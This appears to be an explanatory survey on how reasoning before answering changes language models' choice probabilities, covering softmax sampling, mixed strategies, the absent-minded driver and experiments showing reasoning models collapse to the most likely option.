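# How reasoning before answering changes the probabilities with which a language model chooses

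## What it means for a language model to choose with a given probability

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text, and many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. People also use these models to make decisions, some of which call for randomness. For example, a tax office audits at random to deter evasion, and a shop varies the timing of its sales so that rivals cannot predict its prices. Suppose someone tells a model to answer A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.7. The model writes a few lines of reasoning, notes that B is more likely, and answers B. If someone repeats the instruction a hundred times, the model answers B every time.

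No single one of these answers is wrong. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would answer B seven times in ten on average. It would give ten Bs in a row in about 3 percent of ten-answer runs (0.7 to the tenth power), and twenty in a row less than once in a thousand twenty-answer runs. The failure shows only across many replies, and the reasoning in any one of them may look quite careful. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, quotes a model that worked out that it should in effect be flipping a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one," and named an option.

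### Tokens, sampling and temperature

A language model builds its text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, set out what happens next. A formula known as softmax turns the scores z into probabilities:

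p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called temperature. A separate procedure, the decoder, then selects a token. A greedy decoder always takes the most probable one. A sampling decoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each token, with lengths equal to the tokens' probabilities. It then generates a pseudo-random number in that interval and takes the token whose segment contains it. If A has probability 0.3 and B has 0.7, a number below 0.3 gives A and any other number gives B. The chosen token is added to the text, and the model scores the vocabulary again using the longer text as input.

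A language model can make a 30/70 choice if the probabilities are 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B when the decoder draws the answer. Writing "0.3" in the instruction does not guarantee this. At T = 1, the score of B would have to exceed the score of A by the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3, about 0.85. The trained model computes this gap from the text so far, and no step in the computation sets it directly from the number in the instruction. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) also points out that a model samples tokens, while a decision is a choice among actions, and a token need not correspond to an action. For example, "move left" and "move right" begin with the same token, so the draw of the first token does not determine the direction.

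Changing the temperature, which controls how random the draw is, does not reliably give an option a chosen probability. Lower values concentrate probability on the top-scoring tokens and higher values spread it out. In a worked example with four candidate tokens, Hydari and Iqbal get a probability of 0.637 for the leading candidate at T = 1, 0.869 at T = 0.5 and 0.453 at T = 2. Temperature adjusts the model's existing probabilities without reference to any target. A model that happened to give B exactly 0.7 at T = 1 would give it about 0.84 at T = 0.5 and 0.60 at T = 2. If the scores instead gave B a probability of 0.99, a temperature of roughly 5.4 would bring it down to 0.7, but it would also make the choice of every other word in the reply more random, and a different question would need a different value. Many users cannot set the temperature anyway. According to Nette's *Options and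 Reasoning Effort*, part of the documentation of an open-source web framework, some current reasoning models reject a request that sets the temperature, and others silently ignore the setting.

### Reasoning traces and separate calls

A model's reasoning trace, also called its chain of thought, is the text it generates before its final answer. The model generates this text like any other, one token at a time, adding each token to the input for the next. OpenAI's developer guide says a trace can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. OpenAI does not show users the raw trace, and its GPT-6.2 models reject requests to turn reasoning off.

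If a model allows reasoning to be turned off, it can reply to the A-or-B instruction with a single token. An option's probability in that case is its immediate-answer probability. With reasoning on, the model first samples hundreds or thousands of tokens, and the probabilities for the answer depend on that text, which may already contain a sentence that decides the answer.

A call is one independent query to a model. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the company's interface as stateless, meaning that a developer who wants to continue a conversation must resend all of it each time. An optional beta feature keeps a conversation on the company's side for a few minutes, so the developer sends only what is new. With or without this feature, a fresh call with the same instruction contains no trace of earlier calls.

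A person told to choose A 30 percent of the time and B otherwise could keep a tally and, after seven Bs, put in a few As. A language model can't do this across separate calls, because the hundredth call receives exactly the same text as the first. Each call has to produce A with probability 0.3 on its own.

Calls that share only a prompt, a model and its settings give independent draws from the same distribution. This overall choice distribution describes how often each option comes up across many calls, averaged over all the reasoning traces the model might produce. If it gives A 30 percent, a thousand calls will yield about 300 As, and the count will fall between 270 and 330 in roughly 95 of 100 such sets of calls. The draws are independent only if each call uses fresh random numbers. Hydari and Iqbal note that the same input, decoder settings and pseudo-random stream reproduce the same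 text, at least when the numerical conditions on the machine are also the same.

### Matching pennies

A mixed strategy is a plan to choose among actions at random with fixed probabilities. The usual example is matching pennies, in which two players each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails and then reveal their pennies at the same time. The player called Even wins the other's penny if the two match, and the player called Odd wins if they differ.

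Suppose Even shows heads with probability q. If Odd always shows tails, Odd wins a penny with probability q and loses one with probability 1 − q, for an average gain of 2q − 1 pennies per round. If Odd always shows heads, the average gain is 1 − 2q. One of these is positive unless q is exactly one half. At q = 0.7 Odd can win an average of 0.4 pennies per round, and at q = 1 a whole penny. Odd can do this using only a record of past play, without any insight into Even's reasoning. If many copies of one model play as Even, Odd may be able to use a record of some copies against the others.

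The right probabilities need not be equal. Foster uses a version by the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt in which one player, Row, chooses Top or Bottom and wants to match, while the other, Column, chooses Left or Right and wants to mismatch. Row earns k for Top against Left, 2 for Bottom against Right, and 1 otherwise. Column earns 2 for a mismatch and 1 for a match. If Column plays Left with probability l, Row can expect kl + (1 − l) from Top and l + 2(1 − l) from Bottom. Unless these are equal, Row will choose the better option and Column will want to mismatch it. They are equal when l = 1/k, so with k = 4, Column should play Left a quarter of the time. Row should play Top half the time whatever k is, because Row's probabilities have to make Column's two options equally good, and Column's earnings do not depend on k.

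A model playing Column that works this out has an intended distribution of 25 percent Left and 75 percent Right. The term also covers a distribution stated in the instruction, as in the opening case.

### Identical calls and the absent-minded driver

Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, state that a lone agent that never forgets anything has no strict reason to randomize, but an agent with imperfect recall may have one. The first claim holds because the expected payoff of a random choice is a weighted average of the options' payoffs, which cannot exceed the payoff of the best option. An agent can have imperfect recall without any failure of memory. They argue that it can be useful to treat all the running copies of one program as a single agent, which has imperfect recall because no copy has all the information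 that the others have.

Their example is a program that recommends content on many people's phones, whose makers want to find out over one day what people like. The phones cannot communicate with the makers during that day. If the program follows a fixed rule, every phone shows the same thing and the makers learn very little. If each phone picks at random, the makers learn about many kinds of content at once.

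Chance is necessary in such cases because of a kind of imperfect recall called absentmindedness. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as being unable to tell, when making a decision, whether one has been in the same situation before. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997), following earlier work by John Isbell, proves that without absentmindedness, some plan that doesn't use chance always does at least as well as any random one. If each phone had a serial number that the program could read, the makers could assign sports to the odd numbers and news to the even ones without randomizing. Calls with identical prompts have no such number, so they can't be divided this way.

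The standard example comes from the same paper by Piccione and Rubinstein. A driver sits in a bar, planning the trip home along a highway with two exits. The first leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0. The second leads home, with a payoff of 4. A driver who takes neither ends up at a motel, with a payoff of 1. The two exits look alike, and a driver who reaches one will not remember whether they have already passed the other.

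Getting home requires continuing at the first junction and exiting at the second, and no fixed rule can do that, because the rule has to prescribe the same action at both. "Always exit" pays 0 and "always continue" pays 1. Now let the driver continue with probability p at each junction, independently. The trip ends at home with probability p(1 − p) and at the motel with probability p², so the expected payoff is

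4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The average payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where the slope, 4 − 6p, is zero and the payoff is 4/3. A coin toss, p = 1/2, gives 1.25, which also beats both fixed rules. At p = 2/3 the driver gets home in only two trips out of nine.

The driver has to make a new random draw at each junction. If he tossed a coin in the bar and then followed one fixed rule all night, his expected payoff would be a weighted average of 0 and 1, which cannot exceed 1. Piccione and Rubinstein call this single draw at the start a "mixed strategy" and the junction-by-junction plan a "behavioral" strategy. Writing on language models mostly uses "mixed strategy" for both. When two calls to a model represent the two junctions, their draws need to be independent, because two calls certain to give the same answer are no better than a fixed rule.

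Piccione and Rubinstein thought the example paradoxical because a driver who recalculates at a junction finds reasons to drop the plan, even though neither the road nor the payoffs have changed since the bar. Under the plan of continuing with probability 2/3, the driver reaches the second junction two-thirds as often as the first, and so should put probability 0.6 on being at the first. Given that belief, and assuming that any new rule will also apply at the next junction, the best probability of continuing is 1/3. Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations at the planning stage and at the junction differ but are not inconsistent. Their dispute is about how to reason at the junction. Someone who writes one prompt for many calls is choosing a single rule for all of them, as the driver does in the bar, so the best probability for them is 2/3.

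### Finding, stating and producing the probabilities

For a model in the driver's place, finding the right probabilities means deriving 2/3 from the payoffs. Stating them means writing "continue with probability 2/3". Producing choices at those frequencies means that about 600 of 900 calls with the same prompt end in "continue". Foster similarly separates selecting a mixed strategy from implementing it, and Gu and colleagues separate inferring a policy from acting randomly according to it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, call the gap between describing a distribution and sampling from it the KNOWS/DOES split.

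A model can have either of these abilities without the other. If a model concluded that it should choose Left half the time in the game with k = 4, and did so in exactly half of its calls, it would be producing its intended distribution, but that distribution would be wrong. The model in the opening case fails to produce the right distribution even though the instruction supplies it, and it may well repeat the probabilities correctly in its reasoning before it answers B. Foster has a task of this kind, with the probabilities written into the prompt, no opponent and no prizes, so a mismatch cannot come from choosing the wrong mix.

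To study how reasoning changes the probabilities of a choice, we ask whether the overall distribution of the choices a model produces matches the intended distribution, wherever the intended one came from. A reader can check the derivation and the stated probabilities in a single reasoning trace, if the provider shows it. Measuring how often the model makes each choice requires calling it many times and counting the answers.

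## Where the randomness enters when a model reasons before answering

When a model is told to choose A 30 percent of the time and reasons before answering, the random draws that select the words of its reasoning trace can settle the choice before it draws the answer. This can happen even though the instruction seems to concern the draw of the answer. Counting the answers over many calls does not show when, during a call, chance decided between the options.

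### The formula

Write x for the prompt, z for a complete reasoning trace and a for an answer. The probability that a call ends in a is

P(a|x) = Σ P(z|x) · P(a|x,z)

The sum runs over every trace the model could write. P(z|x) is the probability that the model writes the trace z after the prompt x. It is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in z, each conditioned on the prompt and the tokens before it. P(a|x,z) is the probability of the answer a given the prompt and that trace. Multiplying the two gives the probability of that trace followed by that answer, and summing over all traces gives the total probability of the answer.

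This is the law of total probability, so it holds for every model that writes a trace and then answers, even if the trace is nonsense. Nobody can compute the sum directly, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^2500 possible traces of 500 tokens. Researchers instead estimate it by sampling traces.

The same formula appears in work on improving answers to mathematics and coding problems. In *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026) point out that each trace has its own distribution over answers, and that a single reply reflects only one trace. A single reply is therefore weak evidence of how much support an answer has across all the traces the model might have written.

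### An example with three kinds of trace

As a made-up example, suppose a prompt tells a model to choose A with probability 0.30 and B with probability 0.70, and the model's reasoning traces fall into three kinds.

| Kind of trace | Probability of the trace | Probability of A after it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settles on B | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.0085 |
| Settles on A | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.0990 |
| Leans strongly to A | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |
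| All traces | 1.00 | | 0.1550 |

The model chooses A in 15.5 percent of calls, about half the intended 30 percent. The total variation distance between the intended and actual distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, is 0.145. No trace in the table gives A a probability near 30 percent.

Four different probabilities of A are easy to confuse here:

- The intended distribution, which the prompt states, gives A 0.30.
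- The path-conditional probability is P(A|x,z), the probability of A after one particular completed trace. It is 0.01, 0.99 or 0.95, depending on the trace.
- The overall choice distribution is P(a|x), and it gives A 0.155.
- The immediate-answer probability, with reasoning turned off, does not appear in the table. It could be 0.02 or 0.60 without changing anything there.

### How much of the chance lies in the trace

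Let Y be 1 if a call ends in A and 0 if it ends in B. A variable of this kind has variance p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a 1, so the variance of Y is 0.155 × 0.845, or about 0.131. The law of total variance splits this into two parts. Writing p(z) for P(A|x,z),

Var(Y) = E[p(z)(1 − p(z))] + Var(p(z))

The first part is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the trace is complete:

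0.85 × 0.0099 + 0.10 × 0.0099 + 0.05 × 0.0475 ≈ 0.012

The second part is the spread of the path-conditional probabilities around their average of 0.155:

0.85 × 0.145² + 0.10 × 0.835² + 0.05 × 0.795² ≈ 0.119

About 91 percent of the variance (0.119 of 0.131) comes from which trace the model samples, and the other 9 percent comes from the final draw of the answer. If every trace instead ended with a probability of 0.30 for A, the variance would be 0.21, all from the final draw.

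A researcher who can feed a trace back into the model can see the difference by resampling, which means cutting a trace at some point and generating many continuations. In the example, if she keeps a trace that settles on B and resamples only the answer a hundred times, she should expect about one A. If she resamples the trace each time as well, she should expect 15 or 16 As.

### How the probability moves during a trace

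Each token of the trace can make A more or less likely, so the choice between A and B can be settled before the trace is complete. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) show how to track this in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*. After the first k tokens of a trace, they average the answer probabilities over every way the model might continue, which gives a distribution over final answers given the text so far. The sequence of these distributions, from the empty trace to the complete one, is the answer-distribution trajectory.

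Let p(k) be the probability of A in this sequence after k tokens. Suppose the model is about to draw the next token, and that it will draw token t with probability q(t). If it does draw t, the probability of A becomes p(k+1; t). By the law of total probability,

p(k) = Σ q(t) · p(k+1; t)

The right-hand side is the expected value of the next probability, so the current probability always equals the expected next one, whatever the trace contains so far. A sequence with this property is a martingale. *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026), a paper on how language models select text, compares a martingale to a fair game, in which a player's expected holdings after the next round equal the current holdings. Applying the equation repeatedly shows that the expected value at every later point is p(0), the value before the model has written anything. At that point the average runs over all traces,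 so p(0) is the overall probability P(A|x), which is 0.155 in the example.

At the end of the trace, p(k) equals the path-conditional probability, and once the model has answered, it is either 1 or 0. The average of p(k) stays at 0.155 throughout, but on average p(k) gets closer to 0 or 1 along the way. The remaining uncertainty after k tokens is p(k)(1 − p(k)), and the next token reduces it in expectation by exactly the variance of that token's effect on p. The expected reduction is therefore large when the token could change p a lot and zero when it cannot affect the choice.

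To see this in the example, suppose that 80 percent of traces open by noting that B is more likely, and that all of these settle on B. The other 20 percent open with a remark about being unpredictable. Of these, a quarter settle on B, half settle on A and a quarter lean strongly to A. This reproduces the rates in the table. After the first kind of opening, the probability of A is 0.01. After the second it is

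0.25 × 0.01 + 0.50 × 0.99 + 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.735

The average is still 0.80 × 0.01 + 0.20 × 0.735 = 0.155, but the opening sentence now accounts for 64 percent of the total variance (0.084 of 0.131). The rest of the trace accounts for 27 percent and the answer for 9 percent.

The fair-game property also limits how often the probability of A can get close to 1 during a trace. If it starts at 0.155, it can reach 0.9 in at most 0.155/0.9 of calls, or about 17 percent, because otherwise the average would exceed 0.155. The reasoning within the traces can't raise the overall rate of A, since p(0) already averages over all possible traces. Changing that rate requires changing the prompt, the model or the settings.

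The movement is fair only if nobody selects traces by how they ended. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study the probability that a model will reach the correct answer from a partial trace. They prove that among traces that end correctly, this probability never falls on average from one token to the next. The same holds for A in the example. Among calls that end in A, the path-conditional probability of A averages 0.92, up from 0.155 at the start. Among calls that end in B, it averages 0.014. Weighting these averages by the probabilities of ending in A and B, 0.155 and 0.845, gives 0.155 again. Someone who read only the transcripts that ended in A would think that reasoning steadily leads the model towards A.

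Single traces are much less smooth than the averages. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, Bachmann and colleagues counted 15 to 45 percent of correct traces as free of setbacks, depending on the model. Their theorem concerns an average, so it allows drops in any single trace, although they describe the drops as going against it. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues show a trace in which 12 is the most probable answer at first, but 18 later becomes more probable.

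Both groups mostly used questions with one right answer, so their curves show how traces settle on a solution. Neither group tested how a model carries out a random choice. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues generated 16 continuations at each point they examined, which gives a standard error of about 0.09 for a probability of 0.155, too large to reliably distinguish 0.155 from 0.30 at a single point. Bachmann and colleagues generally used 128 continuations, which reduces the error to about 0.03. The continuations have to use the same temperature and other settings as the original trace. Otherwise they estimate the probabilities of a different process, and the fair-game property no longer holds.

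### Why the starting value is not the immediate-answer probability

p(0) is an average over everything the model might write before it answers, so it is not a first inclination that the reasoning then revises. The immediate-answer probability leaves out all of that writing. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, give the two quantities different symbols for this reason.

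Suppose a model almost never gets the product of two four-digit numbers right when it has to answer at once, but almost always gets it right after working through the steps. The immediate-answer probability of the correct product is then close to 0. The overall probability is close to 1, and so is p(0), even though the model has not yet written any steps.

In the formula, the immediate-answer probability is P(a|x,z) for an empty trace z. That is one term in a very large sum, and it has almost no weight if the model rarely leaves its trace empty. A perfectly coherent forecaster's probability before thinking would equal the average of the probabilities it expected to hold afterwards. But a language model computes its immediate answer from a different input than its answers after reasoning, and nothing in that computation forces the immediate-answer probability to match the average over traces.

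The same distinction applies partway through a trace. A researcher can stop the model after k tokens and make it answer immediately, or let it finish many times from that point and count the answers. Only the second method estimates p(k). Immediate answers can drift in one direction on average as k increases, because they leave out the reasoning still to come.

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) compares trial answers at intermediate steps with the final answer. It reports that in five reasoning models, 41 to 52 percent of reasoning tokens came after the first match. When there are only two options, a match is weaker evidence that the choice was settled, because the answers would often match by chance even if the choice were still open.

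### Two ways to match the intended distribution

Under the formula, a model can choose A 30 percent of the time overall in two basic ways. It can end every trace with a probability of 0.30 for A and leave the choice to the final draw. Or it can write traces that almost determine the choice, with 30 percent of them favouring A. Combinations of the two also work, because the path-conditional probabilities only need to average 0.30.

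A model bypasses its intended distribution when its reasoning traces end with answer probabilities that differ from the intended ones. It may have worked out the right probabilities and written them down, but it never samples from them. In the example, the model bypasses the 30/70 distribution on every trace.

Bypassing does not by itself make the overall distribution wrong. Suppose the model in the example wrote both kinds of A-favouring trace twice as often, so that the three rates were 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The probability of A would be

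0.70 × 0.01 + 0.20 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.30

This matches the intention exactly, although the probability of A after each trace is still 0.01, 0.99 or 0.95. An opponent who saw only the answers from independent calls could not distinguish this model from one that ended every trace at 0.30, but an opponent who could read each trace before the answer would predict nearly every choice. Game theorists call a related idea purification, in which each player makes a definite choice that depends on private details, so the choices look random to others.

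The match also depends on how many traces go into each decision. A common technique called self-consistency samples several traces and returns the answer that most of them reach. This helps when one answer is right, but it distorts an intended mix of answers. If 30 percent of single calls end in A, a majority vote over eleven calls returns A only about 8 percent of the time. Arzhantsev and colleagues propose a softer version that raises each answer's overall probability to a power and rescales the results to add up to 1. Squaring 0.30 and 0.70 and rescaling would reduce A to 15.5 percent.

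### What token probabilities measure after a trace

Some interfaces report the probability of each token the model produced. If the model answers at once, the probability reported for the answer token is the immediate-answer probability, which can be read from a single call. After a reasoning trace, the reported value is a path-conditional probability, the probability of the answer given that particular trace.

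In the example, these figures would show the model choosing between A and B with near certainty almost every time. The more likely option has an average probability of 0.988 at the end of the trace. But A and B both come up regularly, and a single reply doesn't show that 15.5 percent of calls end in A.

Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) give this as a reason to be careful with token probabilities in *Flipping Against All Odds*, a study of how well language models imitate biased coins. They write that after reasoning, the scores reflect the probability of an outcome given the reasoning for that outcome, not the probability the model was supposed to use. They counted answers instead, making 100 calls for each of 101 target probabilities from 0 to 1. A hundred calls are usually enough to tell the two rates in the example apart, since a rate of 0.155 gives about 15 or 16 As with a standard deviation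 of 3.6, and a rate of 0.30 gives about 30 with a standard deviation of 4.6.

Gu and colleagues make the same point about models asked to pick a random digit. A model may already have committed to a digit by the end of its trace. One summary of a trace by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, includes the sentence "I'll pick 7", and the answer is 7. To look at token probabilities, Gu and colleagues turned reasoning off. One open model, OLMo 3 7B Think, then gave the digit 3 a probability of 69 percent, compared with 10 percent for an even choice among ten digits. That is the probability when the model answers immediately, and it may differ when the same model reasons first.

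A similar problem appears in research on whether a model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) tested models that answer questions about images. Reasoning often made the models more accurate, but it made answer-token probabilities worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. In one case the correct measurement was 2 inches, and the model's confidence in its wrong answer, 3 inches, rose sharply as the trace converged on it. The paper calls this effect implicit answer conditioning. The trace already implies the answer, so the answer's probability mostly measures whether it agrees with the trace. Agreement among ten separately sampled answers remained a reliable guide to accuracy. The paper studies error rather than deliberate randomness, but answer-token probabilities measure the same term of the formula, P(a|x,z), in both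 cases.

Token probabilities can still help if a researcher averages them over many independently sampled traces, because that average estimates P(a|x). Averaging probabilities instead of counting answers removes the randomness of the final draw. This saves little work in a case like the example, where it lowers the variance per call from 0.131 to 0.119, so she would still need about 91 calls to match the precision of 100 counted answers.

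### Why temperature is a poor repair

If the final probabilities are too extreme, raising the temperature would seem to be the obvious remedy. Jang and colleagues worked out how high it would have to go for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, when it answered directly without a trace. They measured the gap between the scores of the top two options in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm. A gap of 14 nats means that at T = 1 the leading option is e^14 times as likely as the other, or about 1.2 million times. Since temperature divides the gap, and a 70/30 split needs one of 0.847, the required temperature is

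T = 14 / 0.847 ≈ 16.5

At 2, the highest setting the interface allowed, the gap would still be 7 nats, and the less likely option would come up about once in 1,100 calls.

On the 70/30 task the gap was 14.75 nats, so producing the 70/30 split would require a temperature of 17.4. Without any instruction about probabilities the gap was only 6.5 nats, so telling the model to mix the options made its choice more extreme. For a choice among five options with intended probabilities from 0.40 down to 0.05, Jang and colleagues calculated that the temperature would have to be at least about 56.

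Even if an interface allowed such settings, they would affect every token, not just A and B. Suppose the other 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary all scored 20 nats below the leading option. At T = 17, each would be about 0.31 times as likely as it, and their combined probability would be about 30,000 times that of the leading option. The model would almost never produce either letter unless the decoder excluded all other tokens. Gu and colleagues saw a milder form of this when they raised the temperature as far as 10. The samples still failed statistical tests against the target distribution, and the models often failed to put their answer in the required format.

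Reasoning adds another difficulty because temperature never changes which option is ahead. In the example, if the temperature of about 5.4 that turns 0.99 into 0.70 applied only to the answer, A would have the intended probability of 0.30 after a trace that settles on B, but 0.70 after a trace that settles on A. Over all three kinds of trace, A would come up in about 36 percent of calls. A temperature of about 3.6 would bring the overall rate to 30 percent, but finding that value requires knowing how often the model writes each kind of trace.

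The same temperature usually applies to both the trace and the answer, so raising it also changes those rates. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues found that higher temperatures kept more answers possible and delayed the point at which a trace settled on one. This makes the traces more varied, but it does not steer them towards choosing A 30 percent of the time. In Foster's tests of immediate answers, no temperature brought any of the three open models to the stated probabilities.

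## Measured choices with and without reasoning

Few studies compare the same model's answers with reasoning on and off, which is the most direct way to find out how reasoning changes its choices. Others vary the length of the reasoning, ask for it in the prompt, or test only models that reason. The results conflict, partly because the experiments differ and partly because the error scores don't show what the models were doing.

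### Nine stated probabilities, six models

The largest comparison is Foster's, from November 2026. In each prompt, Foster asked the model to choose one of two letters, such as J and F, and gave the probability with which it should choose a particular one. Foster used nine probabilities: one half, four smaller values (1/100, 1/10, 1/4 and 1/3), and one minus each of those four (99/100, 9/10, 3/4 and 2/3). To get an immediate answer, Foster asked for only the letter. To get a reasoned answer, Foster asked the model to think step by step and finish with the sentence "Therefore, I choose X."

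Models often favour a particular letter or list position, so a single wording could make a model look biased or balanced by accident. Foster therefore wrote 12 versions of the prompt for each probability, combining three pairs of letters, two ways of assigning the probabilities to the letters, and two listing orders. Averaging over the 12 versions cancels out a fixed preference for one letter or position.

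Three of the models, Qwen3.8 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, have published weights, so Foster could run them locally, switch reasoning on and off in the same model, and keep the temperature at 1. Each gave 40 valid answers per version, or 480 per probability. The other three, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, answered only with reasoning, 120 times per probability.

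| Model | Mean error, immediate | Mean error, reasoning | Less likely letter, immediate | Less likely letter, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 | 9.1 | 18.4 | 14.7% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 | 18.2 | 17.6 | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 29.8 | 18.7 | 37.8% | 1.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | – | 16.8 | – | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | – | 18.7 | – | 0.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | 15.5 | – | 0% |

The mean error is the average gap, in percentage points, between the stated probability of a letter and how often the model chose it. With two options, one point of error equals a total variation distance of 0.01. The last two columns cover only the eight unequal probabilities, where a model that followed the instructions would choose the less likely letter 17.3 percent of the time.

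With reasoning, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 chose the letter with the higher intended probability in all 3,840 of their replies when the intended probabilities were unequal. If they had followed the instructions, they would have chosen the other letter about 666 times. Haiku and Gemini also chose the letter with the higher intended probability every time, in 960 replies each.

Reasoning doubled the error of one model, barely changed that of another and cut that of the third by 11 points. These effects differed because the models' immediate answers differed; after reasoning, all three behaved in nearly the same way. Qwen3.8's immediate answers roughly followed the instructions. It chose the named letter 12 percent of the time when the stated probability was 1/10, 21 percent at 1/4 and 31 percent at 1/3, but it was further off at 1/100 (18 percent) and 2/3 (89 percent). With reasoning, each of these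 rates became either 0 or 100 percent.

When the stated probabilities were unequal, Gemma 4 chose the more likely letter in every immediate answer, so there was no bias towards the letter named in the instruction for reasoning to remove. Without reasoning, Nemotron favoured whichever letter the instruction named, choosing it 56 percent of the time even when its stated probability was 1/100. With reasoning, it nearly always chose the more likely letter. This greatly reduced its error, but the model still didn't choose the letters in the stated proportions.

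For comparison, consider a model that always takes the mode and splits its answers evenly when the two letters are tied. Its errors at 1/100, 1/10, 1/4 and 1/3 are 1, 10, 25 and 33.3 points. They are the same on the other side of one half, and the error at one half is zero. The mean is

2 × (1 + 10 + 25 + 33.3) / 9 ≈ 15.4

If the model also gave the same letter every time at one half, the mean error would rise to 21.0. All six reasoning models fall between these two values, and most of the difference among the models comes from the one-half case, where the two letters are tied. Gemini has the lowest error because it chose the named letter 51 percent of the time in that case, and Qwen3.8's error is higher because it chose the named letter 77 percent of the time. Chance alone would give a model that sampled correctly an error of about 1.3 points with 480 answers per probability, or 2.5 with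 120.

With reasoning on at a temperature of 1, Qwen3.8's choices at unequal probabilities were more predictable than when it answered immediately at a temperature of 0.25. In those immediate answers, its error was 17.6 points and it chose the less likely letter 1.6 percent of the time.

### Response curves that jump at one half

Nine probabilities can't show exactly where a model switches from one option to the other. *Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) tested more closely spaced probabilities. It asked eight models to answer "1" with probability p and "0" otherwise, with 100 separate calls for each value of p. For every model, the graph of the share of 1s against p was close to a step, with almost no 1s below p = 0.5 and almost all 1s above it, rather than the diagonal line that following the instruction would produce. At p = 0.45, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in 2 of 100 calls. Raising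 its temperature to 2 had essentially no effect on the curve.

This experiment has no condition with reasoning switched off. Users cannot disable Gemini 2.5 Pro's thinking, so its curve describes reasoned answers. But Gemma 4's immediate answers in Foster's experiment give a curve of the same shape, so the shape is not evidence that reasoning caused it.

Another of their prompts leaves the model to work out the probabilities itself. In RNA sequencing, a short stretch of genetic sequence called a read sometimes matches two genes equally well. The prompt describes such a read, says that 1,000 earlier reads clearly came from gene A and 1,500 from gene B, and asks the model to assign the read so that the overall results reflect the two genes' real activity. The right policy is to answer A 40 percent of the time. Yang and Zhang report that five models reached this policy in their reasoning and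 then almost never answered A. When they varied the numbers of reads, the share of A answers showed the same step at one half. The models may well have needed reasoning to find the 40 percent, but it did not lead them to answer in that proportion.

The rule "always take the most likely option" describes the models' choices between two options well, but it is less reliable when there are more. When the intended probabilities were 50 percent for "0", 40 percent for "1" and 10 percent for "2", the share of "0" ranged from 0 to 100 percent across five models, and some models consistently chose a less likely option.

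### Longer and shorter reasoning

Xiao and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning instead of switching it on and off. They told models to write an analysis of about N words, with N ranging from 0 to 500, before answering 0 or 1. They also ran a version with no length requirement. The comparison used Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4.1-nano and Qwen2.5 72B, which are older models that reason when a prompt asks for it but were not trained to produce long reasoning traces by default.

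Their score adds up the absolute errors over 101 target probabilities from 0 to 1. A step function scores about 25 (24.5 if it splits the tie at one half evenly). A model that sampled correctly would score about 3, because 100 calls per target leave some chance error. When these three models and DeepSeek-V3 chose how long to reason, each averaged close to 20 over four wordings of the task.

The length of the reasoning made little difference. Llama 3.1 did slightly better with longer reasoning, and often did worse when it answered immediately than when it chose how long to reason. GPT-4.1-nano and Qwen2.5 did not consistently improve with longer reasoning, and in some cases their errors grew. The wording of the task had a larger effect. Llama's score fell from 25.4 to 12.5 when the prompt stated the probabilities of both outcomes instead of only the probability of a 1.

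A score near 25 can come from a step function, but it can also come from producing too many 1s, as Llama did with the wording that mentioned only the probability of a 1. Scores from different studies are also hard to compare directly because the target probabilities differ. Always taking the mode would give an average error of about 24 points on this evenly spaced grid of 101 targets, but only 15.4 on Foster's nine probabilities, several of which are close to 0 or 1. The older models' total of 20, an average error of about 20 points, is therefore somewhat better than always taking the mode, while the 18.4 points of Qwen3.8 with reasoning is somewhat worse.

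### Equal and unequal targets

Jang and colleagues compared several ways of asking GPT-4o (2024) to sample from a stated distribution. They made 200 calls for each of five targets. The average total variation distance from the target was 0.52 with a plain request and 0.43 with a prompt that described four reasoning steps. The table below gives the results for each target, which are more informative than the averages. Its last column gives the distance for a model that always returns one of the most likely options.

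| Target | Plain request | Step-by-step prompt | One fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five equal options | 0.743 | 0.700 | 0.800 |
| Fair coin | 0.475 | 0.110 | 0.500 |
| Five options at 40, 10, 0, 10 and 40% | 0.600 | 0.520 | 0.600 |
| Two options at 70 and 30% | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Five options at 50, 20, 10, 10 and 10% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

With the plain request, GPT-4o came close to giving one fixed answer for each target. The step-by-step prompt changed that mainly for the fair coin, which accounts for three quarters of the total improvement. The distance did not change on the two targets with a single most likely option.

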